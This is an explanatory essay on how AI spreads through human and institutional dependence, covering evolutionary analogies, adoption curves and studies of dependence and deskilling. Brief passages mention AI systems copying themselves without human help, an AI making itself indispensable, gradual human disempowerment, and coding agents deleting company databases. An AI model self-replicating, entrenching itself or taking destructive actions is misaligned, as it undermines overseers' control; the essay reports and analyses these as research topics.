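# How AI systems multiply through human and institutional dependence

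## What does it mean for AI to reproduce through dependence?

Indirect reproduction of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people and institutions, rather than the AI systems themselves, make the systems more numerous or build successors that inherit their traits. They may do so simply because the systems are useful, or because they have come to depend on them, so that giving them up now would be harder than never adopting them would have been. The subject draws on evolutionary biology and the economics of technology, and its central idea is older than the computer.

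*Babbage Meets Darwin*, a book chapter on the history of ideas about self-replicating machines, reports that the English writer Samuel Butler got a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after arriving in New Zealand. In June 1863 the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pen name Cellarius. In a tone that is hard to tell from satire, Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life with its own lines of descent. He wrote that the pocket watch descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. He argued that machines are selected by their usefulness to people, as plants and animals are by natural selection. Since machines cannot breed, he wrote, they are "entirely dependent upon man for even the continuance of their species".

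Butler thought the dependence ran the other way too. Every day, more people were spending their working lives tending and improving machines. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine, and adds that if people can no longer do this, "the mischief is already done".

Samuel Butler returned to the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has got rid of its machinery. The novel includes the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to do so. The treatise addresses the objection that machines have no reproductive system because people have to make them. It answers that red clover cannot reproduce unless a bumblebee carries its pollen, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. Manufacturers also compete on the machines' behalf, since one who neglects better machinery loses to one who adopts it. The clover example shows only that a thing can have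 descendants without producing them unaided, and it leaves out design. Engineers redesign machines from one generation to the next, which bees do not do to clover, so people are closer to plant breeders than to pollinators.

Safety researchers have mostly studied self-copying, in which an AI system makes and runs a copy of itself without human help, rather than reproduction through dependence. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) found that 11 of the 32 systems they tested could copy themselves. Safeguards against self-copying, such as restricting access to a model's files, don't prevent reproduction through dependence, because people order the copies and approve the data centres that run them. A system can spread this way from one data centre to fifty even if it can't copy a file.

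"Indirect reproduction" is not a standard term, and authors describe the idea in other words. In *Is Software the Result of Top-Down Intelligent Design or Evolution?*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Edward Lee calls programs members of a "technospecies" that replicates "with the help of humans". Successful software earns money, and the money pays for its spread. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes AI systems as replicating through deployment (people putting them to use) and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Lo and Zhao credit Farmer and Belin with describing early artificial life, in 1991, as needing humans to reproduce. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, describes "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction.

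These wordings overlap but aren't interchangeable. Lee and the two economists mean two populations that need each other. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg go further and ask whether humans and AI could fuse into a single "evolutionary individual", much as two microbes once fused into the complex cell. Indirect reproduction doesn't require such a fusion, but the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists growing human dependence on AI among the early signs of one.

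### What can multiply

People who say AI is multiplying may mean different things. Instances, the individual running copies of a model, are the easiest to count. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI, which reported running roughly 10,000 AI agents at once in September 2026 on a Millennium Prize problem about the flow of fluids. An operator can start thousands of instances for one job and switch them all off when it ends, so the number running on a given day is a poor measure of lasting growth.

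A lineage lasts longer. It is a series of models in which later ones inherit weights (the numbers that training adjusts), data, design or behaviour from earlier ones. Traits can persist along a lineage even as they change, which makes it the best candidate for an AI counterpart to a line of descent.

Personas multiply in yet another way. A persona is a stable character that a model displays and that a text prompt can bring back, sometimes in another model. *From Text to Life* (2024), a paper on language models and artificial life, distinguishes system-level self-replication, where a system copies itself, from pattern-level self-replication, where it copies certain outputs or behaviours. A persona is a pattern in this sense. When users save the prompt and paste it into a different company's model, the persona also reproduces indirectly.

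Computing capacity, meaning chips, data centres and the power to run them, grows but has no descendants. A data centre that one company built for its own model can run a competitor's model the following year. Capacity limits how many model instances can exist, but it does not determine whose models will run.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, adds a more speculative candidate, the firm. Businesses vary and compete, but they do not ordinarily have offspring. If a portable AI system contained a firm's routines, accumulated knowledge and training methods, someone could copy the system to a new place and hire new people to work with it, creating something like a daughter firm. His earlier paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), applies the same idea to personal devices, where reproduction requires only transferring the algorithms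 on parents' devices to their children's devices.

### When copying adds up to selection

More copies alone do not make an evolutionary process. The usual test comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, who reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

- **Variation:** individuals in a population differ.
- **Differential reproduction:** those differences affect how well individuals survive and reproduce.
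- **Inheritance:** parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

Lewontin stressed that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve. Traits can be inherited through culture as well as genes. Resources need not be scarce, since a bacterial strain that divides faster will outgrow a slower one even when there is surplus food.

One experiment he describes resembles the case of AI. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put a single strand of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, into a mixture of building blocks and a copying enzyme. The experimenters supplied the enzyme, as people supply the chips and electricity for AI. Copying errors produced variants, and the team added a substance that slows copying. Ordinary RNA now doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, the ordinary strand doubles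 10 times in 41 minutes and the mutant 20.5 times, so the ratio of mutant to ordinary strands rises by a factor of about 1,450. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage. So selection can be strong even among things that rely entirely on outside machinery for their copying, and whoever sets the conditions strongly influences which variant spreads.

Rainey (2026) doubts that present AI systems reproduce in the relevant sense. Companies retrain and update their language models, improvements accumulate, and the system persists "without independent reproduction". On this view, the system is one long-lived thing that changes, with no parent or offspring. Some philosophical definitions are looser. Richard Dawkins defined a replicator as anything of which copies are made, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, and his definition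 does not specify who makes them. Other philosophers require only similarity between generations, not exact copying. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* goes further, using simulations to argue that selection can change a population whose members never reproduce.

Whether Rainey's description fits depends largely on how companies handle their models. It fits if a developer overwrites a model in place. It fits badly where old and new versions run side by side for different customers, or where a second company distils the first company's model into its own, because those cases have recognisable parents and offspring.

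Another important condition for AI, which the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher Samir Okasha, is that the parents with many offspring must, on the whole, be the same parents whose offspring resemble them. Suppose the most popular model on the market is replaced by one that its developer trains from scratch, on new data and with a new design. The old model's popularity has helped fund more AI, but its traits have not been passed on.

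### The loop in three links

As a working definition, AI reproduces through dependence when three things happen in sequence. First, using an AI system makes it harder to do without. Second, that difficulty leads people to fund, defend or build more AI. Third, the AI they build inherits traits from the system they used.

Doing without an AI system gets harder because the alternatives decay. Staff leave, skills fade, and nobody writes down the old procedure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this decay can begin before the AI is any good, through what it calls anticipatory disinvestment. Once a task looks likely to be automated, firms and workers have less reason to invest in learning it, and the lack of skills then makes automation more necessary. This is an argument from incentives, and how much it happens in practice is an empirical question.

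Dependence keeps AI reproducing only if the people who would suffer from losing it renew and enlarge their contracts, oppose rules that threaten their supply, or pay for something bigger. They may do none of these. A hospital that cannot get rid of an old records system, for example, may detest it, keep it running on the smallest possible budget and never buy another like it.

Inheritance is the link that people most easily take for granted, but without it, AI grows without any particular AI reproducing. A developer might start the next model from the current one's weights, or train it on conversations with current users, so that the habits users returned for carry over. AI has an advantage over organisms because it can inherit traits acquired in use, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, points out in its account of *Evolvable AI*, and because engineers can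 improve it by design without waiting for lucky mutations.

The definition leaves open whether the loop amounts to a dangerous kind of evolution. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) argues that this depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. But *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong.

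### Usefulness is not dependence

The loop implies that people will keep paying for AI even when it has stopped being the better option. This is a stronger claim than saying that people buy more of what is useful.

A firm replaced its claims department with an AI system when the system was cheaper. The AI now costs $10,000 a month more than human staff would, and the firm would be better off today if it had never adopted it. But the old department is gone, and rebuilding it would cost $600,000 in recruiting, training, and months of errors. This is a switching cost, the one-off cost of moving to another supplier or method. Going back to human staff would save $10,000 a month, so the firm would need 60 months to recover that cost. A firm that plans three years ahead would count only $360,000 in savings, so it keeps the AI.

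By the monthly comparison, this firm would be better off without the AI, yet the firm depends on it. Staying is rational because leaving would not pay for itself within the three years. The supplier could raise its price by about another $6,600 a month before that changed.

Suppose a second firm's AI saves it $10,000 a month, but the firm has kept its claims staff in other jobs, ready to return within a week. This firm finds the AI useful but depends on it only slightly. Both firms renew their contracts, so they look identical in the supplier's sales figures. The difference between them shows only when something changes, such as a price rise, an outage or a better alternative. The second firm leaves once the AI stops saving it money. Adoption or revenue figures therefore cannot establish dependence by themselves, however fast they rise.

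What the firm depends on also matters. If a rival's AI could take over the claims work for $20,000, the firm depends heavily on AI but very little on its current supplier. Its $600,000 problem keeps money going to AI in general but has little effect on which lineage receives it.

### Why no intention is needed

Kulveit and colleagues base a much larger thesis, gradual disempowerment, on replacements of this kind. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well largely because they depend on people's work and thought. As AI replaces this participation, they argue, humans could gradually lose their influence over all three, perhaps irreversibly. They think this could happen "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI systems.

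The loop can run without the AI system wanting to spread or representing that it is spreading, just as clover spreads with the help of bees without intending to. People make the decision at every link, for ordinary reasons. A manager renews to avoid a $600,000 bill. An investor sees managers renewing and pays for another data centre, and an engineer with a deadline starts from the model that already sells. Lo and Zhao make the same point about lineages: systems whose behaviour happens to support their replication become more common over successive generations.

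An AI system that tried to make itself indispensable could speed up the loop. But the growth might look much the same from outside with or without such an effort, so rising numbers are poor evidence of a motive. A test that found no such motive in a model also wouldn't show that the loop had stopped, because the manager would still face the same bill.

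## How fast is AI spreading compared with earlier technologies?

People and organisations can come to depend on AI only after they adopt it, so adoption limits how far the loop can have progressed. Claims about the speed of adoption vary widely, mostly because people count different things, such as how many people could use an AI system, have tried one or use one every day, or how many organisations run their main work on one.

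### The S-shaped curve

Diffusion, the spread of a technology through a population after its introduction, usually traces an S. Few people adopt at first, then growth speeds up, and it slows again as fewer people remain who haven't adopted. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed an equation for this curve that economists now call the Bass model:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, dF/dt is the speed at which that share grows, and 1 − F is the share who have yet to adopt. The remaining people adopt at a rate p for reasons of their own, such as seeing an advertisement or needing the product, and at a further rate qF because they imitate existing adopters. Imitation gets stronger as F rises, which is why the curve accelerates.

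Sultan, Farley and Lehmann reviewed 213 applications of such models in 1990 and found average values of p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 per year. With these values, a product initially gains 3% of its market per year. Imitation overtakes independent adoption once F, the share of the market that has adopted, passes 0.03/0.38, or about 8%. New adoption peaks after ln(q/p)/(p + q) = 2.54/0.41 ≈ 6.2 years, when 46% of the market has adopted and another 11% is adopting per year. After ten years, 81% has adopted.

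If p is larger than q, new adoption is highest on the first day and falls after that, as can happen when a supplier puts a product in front of everybody at once. The equation has no term for people who give the product up, so it doesn't distinguish users who could stop tomorrow from those who couldn't. F is a share of eventual adopters, and nobody knows in advance how many of them there will be.

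### How long earlier technologies took

The broadest historical comparison is *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which covers two centuries and estimates how long after its invention each of 15 technologies arrived in each of 166 countries. Few countries recorded when their first tractor or telephone arrived, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of the later growth curve. The average lag was 45 years, and it was shorter for newer technologies.

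AI has almost eliminated this kind of lag, since a person with an internet connection can use a new chatbot on the day its maker releases it in their country. But countries also differ in how intensively they use a technology after it arrives. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that this gap between rich and poor countries had widened, even as their lags converged.

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how slowly factories adopted electric power after it became available. Central power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s. At the turn of the century, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half.

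The delay came from the way factories were built. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts that ran through the building, and belts carried the motion to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The bigger gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Owners could then build on one storey, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this required a new building, and owners had little reason to scrap one that was still serviceable. Manufacturing productivity growth jumped in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the jump to the spread of electric motors.

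Rebuilding a factory around electric motors created more dependence than buying them did. An owner who had only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor could have switched back, but not once every machine had its own motor and there were no drive shafts to connect them to a steam engine.

### Access

Access to AI has grown faster than the usual curve would suggest. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, estimated how many people between 2020 and 2024 spoke a language for which at least one conversational model was openly available. They added up the speakers of all such languages, counting bilingual people more than once, and fitted the totals to a Gompertz curve, another S-shaped function:

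L(t) = A·e^(−B·e^(−Ct))

A is the ceiling, C is the rate of growth, and a larger B means a later rise. The team fitted the same function to mobile phones, personal computers, fixed broadband and electric vehicles. Adoption of phones, computers and electric cars followed an S-curve. Adoption of language models (B = 0.927, C = 1.31) rose quickly, without the slow early phase. The fit was good but not perfect (R² = 0.866).

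The spread of language AI looks fast because its figures count access, while the usual figures for phones and computers count devices that people bought. A developer trains one model in hundreds of languages, and its release adds all speakers of those languages to the count, whether or not they ever use it. The researchers also rescaled time separately for each technology, centring it on the middle of that technology's record, so the length of the slow start depends partly on the year the record begins. A count of language software that went back to the 1990s might well show a long slow start.

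There is firmer evidence that developers mostly build new models where there is already plenty of AI. On Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while the lowest-ranked languages gained about four each.

Sign-ups fall between access and use. Suppose a company launches a personal agent, an AI system that carries out tasks for its user, and 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts within six weeks. That would be a little under 3% of the two countries' population, roughly what the average product in the Bass model gains in its first year. But setting up an account takes minutes, and the figure wouldn't measure how many people let the agent do anything that matters to them.

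### Use by individuals

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals in a national survey used generative AI for work in November 2025, with the strongest growth in the most recent quarter.

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), an earlier paper by the economists who run that survey, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, compared AI with the personal computer and the internet, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. Overall, people had taken up generative AI faster than either of the older technologies. At work, it had spread about as fast as the personal computer.

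Their adoption figures also vary widely depending on what is measured. In late 2024, nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. Among those with jobs, 23% had used it for work in the previous week, and 9% used it every working day. All these shares have probably risen since, but the gap between them is a reason to distrust any headline that gives only the largest.

### Use by firms

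Firms report less use than individuals do. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of American firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The share rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms use AI more, but neither figure is the share of workers who use AI. A bank clerk who pastes a letter into a chatbot counts as a user in a survey of individuals, even if the bank reports in a survey of firms that it doesn't use AI.

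More recent numbers are slightly higher. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives 17% to 20% between December and early May. The trade publication TechInformed, citing a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, gives just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026. According to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, which charts the same Census survey, about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest were using AI by August.

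American firms are adopting AI at close to an ordinary pace. With the average values of p and q, a product reaches 21% of its market in 3.7 years. American firms reached 21% about three and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The comparison is rough, since some firms used other kinds of AI long before that, and it assumes that every firm will eventually adopt AI. If only half ever do, adoption is already 42% complete, a level the average product takes 5.8 years to reach. Whether the pace is ordinary or very fast therefore depends on what share of firms will eventually adopt AI, which nobody knows yet.

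In the Census series, the share of firms using AI rose from around 9% in the middle of 2025 to 18% at the end, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the Census Bureau changed its question in November (Federal Reserve, 2026). It had asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about "any of its business functions". A furniture maker that uses AI only to draft job advertisements would now answer yes, but might have answered no before. Some of the growth was real, since the share had risen by 68% in the year to September under the old wording. The old question came closer to measuring use in core operations, the part of the business that David's factories rebuilt.

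A firm could answer yes to the old question if it had used AI just once in the previous two weeks. None of these figures measures how many firms have reorganised their main work around AI.

Firms don't expect a sudden jump in AI use. Between 20% and 23% told the Census Bureau that they expected to be using AI within six months. Such forecasts used to be too high. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. TechInformed reports that their forecasts were about right by the end of 2025.

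### The case for slow institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI's transformative effects would take decades, as electricity's did. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool whose effects depend on what people and institutions do with it, and they think people can stay in control of it. The word doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

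*AI as Normal Technology* separates four stages that headlines lump together. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan's World Bank slides of the same title give an example from programming, where the method is the large language model and the product is an AI code editor. Early adoption means individuals making simple apps with AI, and the adaptation still to come is "extreme personalization". Each stage has its own limits on its speed, and a better model speeds up only some of the stages. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks of not modernising it.

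In September 2025 the newsletter AI as Normal Technology disputed the claim that AI was spreading at record speed, arguing that "deployment is not diffusion". It criticized a popular chart on which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Facebook or Netflix. Social networks grow slowly at first because they are of little use until people's friends join, and Netflix started with a limited catalogue and a subscription fee. A year later, ChatGPT had apparently grown to only 200 million users.

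They also pointed to "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering. Almost a year after these models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day.

That figure is weaker evidence for slow human adaptation than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of thinking models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which included an automatic switch between models. The company had changed a default, so users didn't have to learn anything. Some barriers to adoption are faults in the product, and a supplier can remove those for everyone at once, whereas no supplier could have rebuilt all of a nation's factories at once.

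The two authors concede that AI is probably spreading slightly faster because people don't have to wait for access to it. A family in the 1990s had to wait for the price of a computer and a dial-up connection to fall, and in the meantime picked up some experience at work or at a friend's house. AI's spread feels much faster, they think, because people have to decide about each new use as soon as they hear of it.

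### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI, unlike electricity, which could not redesign a factory, can do some of the work of fitting itself into an organization. It can connect old software to new, draft the revised procedures and answer the staff's questions about them. If it gets good enough at this, past lags will no longer be a guide to how fast it spreads. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe the extreme form of this view, in which superintelligence removes the bottlenecks altogether. They say many heads of AI companies hold it, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics.

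Software engineering is a good test case because AI is very capable there, regulation is light and uptake has been exceptionally fast. AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026) cites research on 100,000 developers who use the code-sharing site GitHub. The research found that AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases of finished software. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that releases grew less because people still have to decide what to build, check the result and take responsibility for it.

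A bottleneck calculation fits this explanation. If writing code takes 26% of the time needed for a release, and eight times the code means eight times the speed, then writing the code drops to about 3% of the old total while everything else still takes 74%. A team can therefore finish about 30% more releases. Even if the code appeared instantly, the gain would be only 35%. Studies cited in the essay put coding at 9% to 61% of developers' time, so 26% is plausible.

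If AI also halved the time spent on deciding and checking, the same team could finish about two and a half times as many releases as before. The disagreement is therefore more about whether people will also hand over judgement and responsibility than about how well AI writes code.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep making decisions and to stay accountable for them. They argue that once AI can make a certain kind of decision, every competitor has access to it, and the valuable human decisions move to a higher level. Law and professional norms can also keep a person accountable for the outcome. Competition is the weak point in this argument, because a firm that lets AI check its own work will be faster and cheaper than one that pays people to check it, at least until something goes badly wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the known disasters, such as coding agents that deleted companies'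 databases, as rare events from which others learn to be careful. But they also call the lack of data on poorly supervised use one of the most critical gaps in the evidence, so they have little data to support their confidence on this point.

Firms may also change before the technology is ready. The same essay cites a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives, in which 21% had made large cuts in headcount in anticipation of AI and 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already deployed. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this mostly to bad forecasting and convenient excuses. They may be right, since 59% of American hiring managers in another survey admitted to playing up AI as a reason for layoffs or hiring freezes. Whatever the motive, the firms have lost those workers, which resembles the anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Where this happens,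 a firm can lose its alternative to AI before the change appears in any adoption figure.

### Where a slow curve ends

Critics also object that slow diffusion is weak evidence about how widely a technology will eventually be adopted. In the Bass model, dividing both p and q by ten delays the peak in new adoption from 6.2 years to 62, but adoption still approaches the same total market. American factories took about four decades from the first central power stations to get half of their drive power from electricity, and the delay did not leave them any less dependent on it in the end. The gradual disempowerment thesis also doesn't require AI to spread quickly, because it concerns a loss of influence that happens step by step.

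Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if the effects of AI arrive over decades, governments, firms and professions will have many chances to shape them. Adoption curves can't show whether they will use those chances.

AI researchers have expected a long gap between capability and use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a large survey from 2023 in which the median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour, which also requires economic deployment, only in 2116. These dates are unreliable, since the estimate for full automation had been 2164 in the survey a year earlier, and rewording a question can move an answer by ten to fifteen years.

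Narayanan and Kapoor have not withdrawn their forecast, but its emphasis has changed. In 2025 they explained that they had said little about recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, because better technical design could not remove bottlenecks outside the technology. They acknowledged in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happened. In November 2026, they and Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organisation, STABL, and made measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement one of its four research directions. In their first tests, which they plan to repeat regularly as models improve, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced.

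Kapoor and colleagues still hold that human and organisational change limits the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities do. But they now put more weight on reforming the institutions that cause the delay. For example, they want to know whether computer simulation could speed up drug testing, so that clinical trials don't hold up the drugs that AI helps to discover. If such reforms succeed, they will remove some of the bottlenecks that the forecast of slow diffusion is based on.

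## How much do people and organisations depend on AI once they use it?

Since adoption figures can't separate dependence from usefulness, researchers have to look at what happens when people lose access to AI.

Suppose a clerk handled 20 insurance claims a day before she had AI and 30 with it. The system then goes down for a month, and she handles 17 a day. Her output has fallen by 13 claims a day, but 10 of those are the gain she got from AI. Only the drop of three below her original level is dependence.

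Measuring dependence requires comparing performance before the AI, with it, and after losing it. Most studies measure only two of these. The result also depends on how long the AI is unavailable. If the system is down for an hour, a claims clerk can wait for it to come back, and nobody learns whether she could have processed the claims without it. Over a year, she may relearn the old method.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the records AI companies keep of their users show people using skills they already have, but rarely show whether anyone is gaining new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but not on the scale at which people now use AI.

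### Italy's month without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned four weeks later. ChatGPT was then only four months old, so the episode is a poor guide to how much people depend on AI after years of working with it. It is still useful evidence because the block cut off a whole country at once, whether or not people wanted to stop.

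Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the activity of more than 36,000 GitHub users to compare programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria, France and Spain. The comparison covered the four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and the four after it. They found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of the Italians' output. But the Italians resolved fewer issues (the bug reports and requests that a software project collects). The chance that a user closed one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, against an average of 1.4%.

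Less experienced users, as measured by the age of their accounts, became slightly more productive without ChatGPT. One possible reason is that the ChatGPT of 2023 often produced faulty code, and beginners were slow to spot the faults.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal during the four-week ban, the eight weeks before it and the four weeks after. Italian output fell by 6.4% during the ban, then returned to its earlier level. The two teams disagree even about the first week, for which Bonabi and colleagues estimate a fall of about 8%. The teams used different comparison countries, and Bonabi and colleagues counted every contribution, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly measured whether a programmer did anything on a given day.

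Both results are averages over all programmers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If one in three Italian programmers used it and the ban didn't affect the rest, a 6.4% average fall would mean a fall of about 19% among users. A complete withdrawal might have had a larger effect, because Italians could still get round the ban with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, and could still use Copilot, GitHub's AI coding tool.

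Neither study compares the ban with the time before ChatGPT existed, so the whole 6.4% could come from losing a useful tool rather than from dependence on it. The recovery doesn't show which it was, because a dependent programmer would also recover once the tool came back.

Investors seem to have expected worse. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that during Italy's ChatGPT ban, shares in the Italian firms most exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse than shares in less exposed firms. Share prices reflect investors' fears as well as actual events, and in April 2023 nobody knew how long the ban would last.

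### Outages and volunteers

Service outages let researchers study many small interruptions in access to AI. Lin Pengkai, Cheng Qiang and Zhao Yue found that trading on American stock exchanges fell during ChatGPT outages, according to Singapore Management University. In *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, Xiaoxue He examined small investors' trading in five-minute intervals and found that their trading volume was 5.6% lower during outages and they made 6.3% fewer trades.

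These falls are good evidence that investors were using ChatGPT to trade, but weak evidence that they depended on it, since an investor who waits an hour may lose nothing. Users also have experience waiting out disruptions. The Asia Business Daily's *How Many Times This Year?* reported ChatGPT's third disruption of 2026 in mid-May.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 10 heavy users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days and keep a diary. Some postponed tasks until the study ended, or dropped them. Others accepted lower standards. One graduate student, for example, stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. A junior developer said he was unable to catch a bug. One student said she would not have taken part in a week when she had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

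The same people also found things they had missed. They understood their work better and felt more that it was their own, and two got more useful help from other people than they usually got from AI. The study can describe what dependence feels like but not how common it is, because colleagues chose participants who already relied heavily on AI, six of the ten were students, and there was no comparison group.

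METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found evidence of this dependence by accident. In August 2025 it began an experiment in which open-source developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Recruiting got harder because more developers didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

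Fifty-seven developers took part in METR's study and supplied more than 800 tasks, so The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* overstates the refusal. METR also thinks that cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50 put some people off.

One developer told METR about avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. That gap shows how useful AI is, but it would show dependence only if the same task had taken this developer less than 20 hours before AI was available, and nobody measured that. Developers can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In METR's earlier experiment, with tools from early 2025, AI made tasks take 19% longer. For developers who took part in both experiments, METR now estimates that AI cuts the time by 18%, but the plausible range is from 38% less time to 9% more. The estimate also leaves out tasks that developers avoided, which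 probably makes AI look less helpful than it is.

Some people use AI even after agreeing not to. In the first pilot for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an experiment from a research programme run by the AI company Anthropic, 35% of the paid online workers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. This may only mean that people paid a flat fee save themselves effort when they can.

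### Losing a skill

During a colonoscopy, doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen while they work. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues examined what happens when doctors who have such a system work without it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI.

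The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors, working without AI, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. This is dependence in the strict sense, because the doctors did worse without AI after it was introduced than they had before.

The study did not randomise doctors or patients, so the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before. The season had also changed. The study covers only the first three months after the introduction, so it can't show whether the doctors would have recovered with practice.

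A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before, during and after a period with AI. A test of dependence needs measurements from all three periods. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

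| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients and found that neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

The trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill. The experienced doctors' results are statistically consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

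Training with AI might even build skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed the records of six doctors and concluded that learning with AI had improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies (*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*). With so few doctors, one unusually talented trainee could account for much of the difference.

### Never learning it

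The experienced doctors had the skill before they started using AI, but a beginner who starts with AI may never acquire it and would then have no earlier level of performance to fall back on.

In their main experiment, Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half could consult an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored about 4 points lower out of 27, a gap the paper reports as 17%, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone.

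How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. The four participants who had it write all the code finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. The seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and because participants chose their own approach, the more curious programmers may simply have asked better questions.

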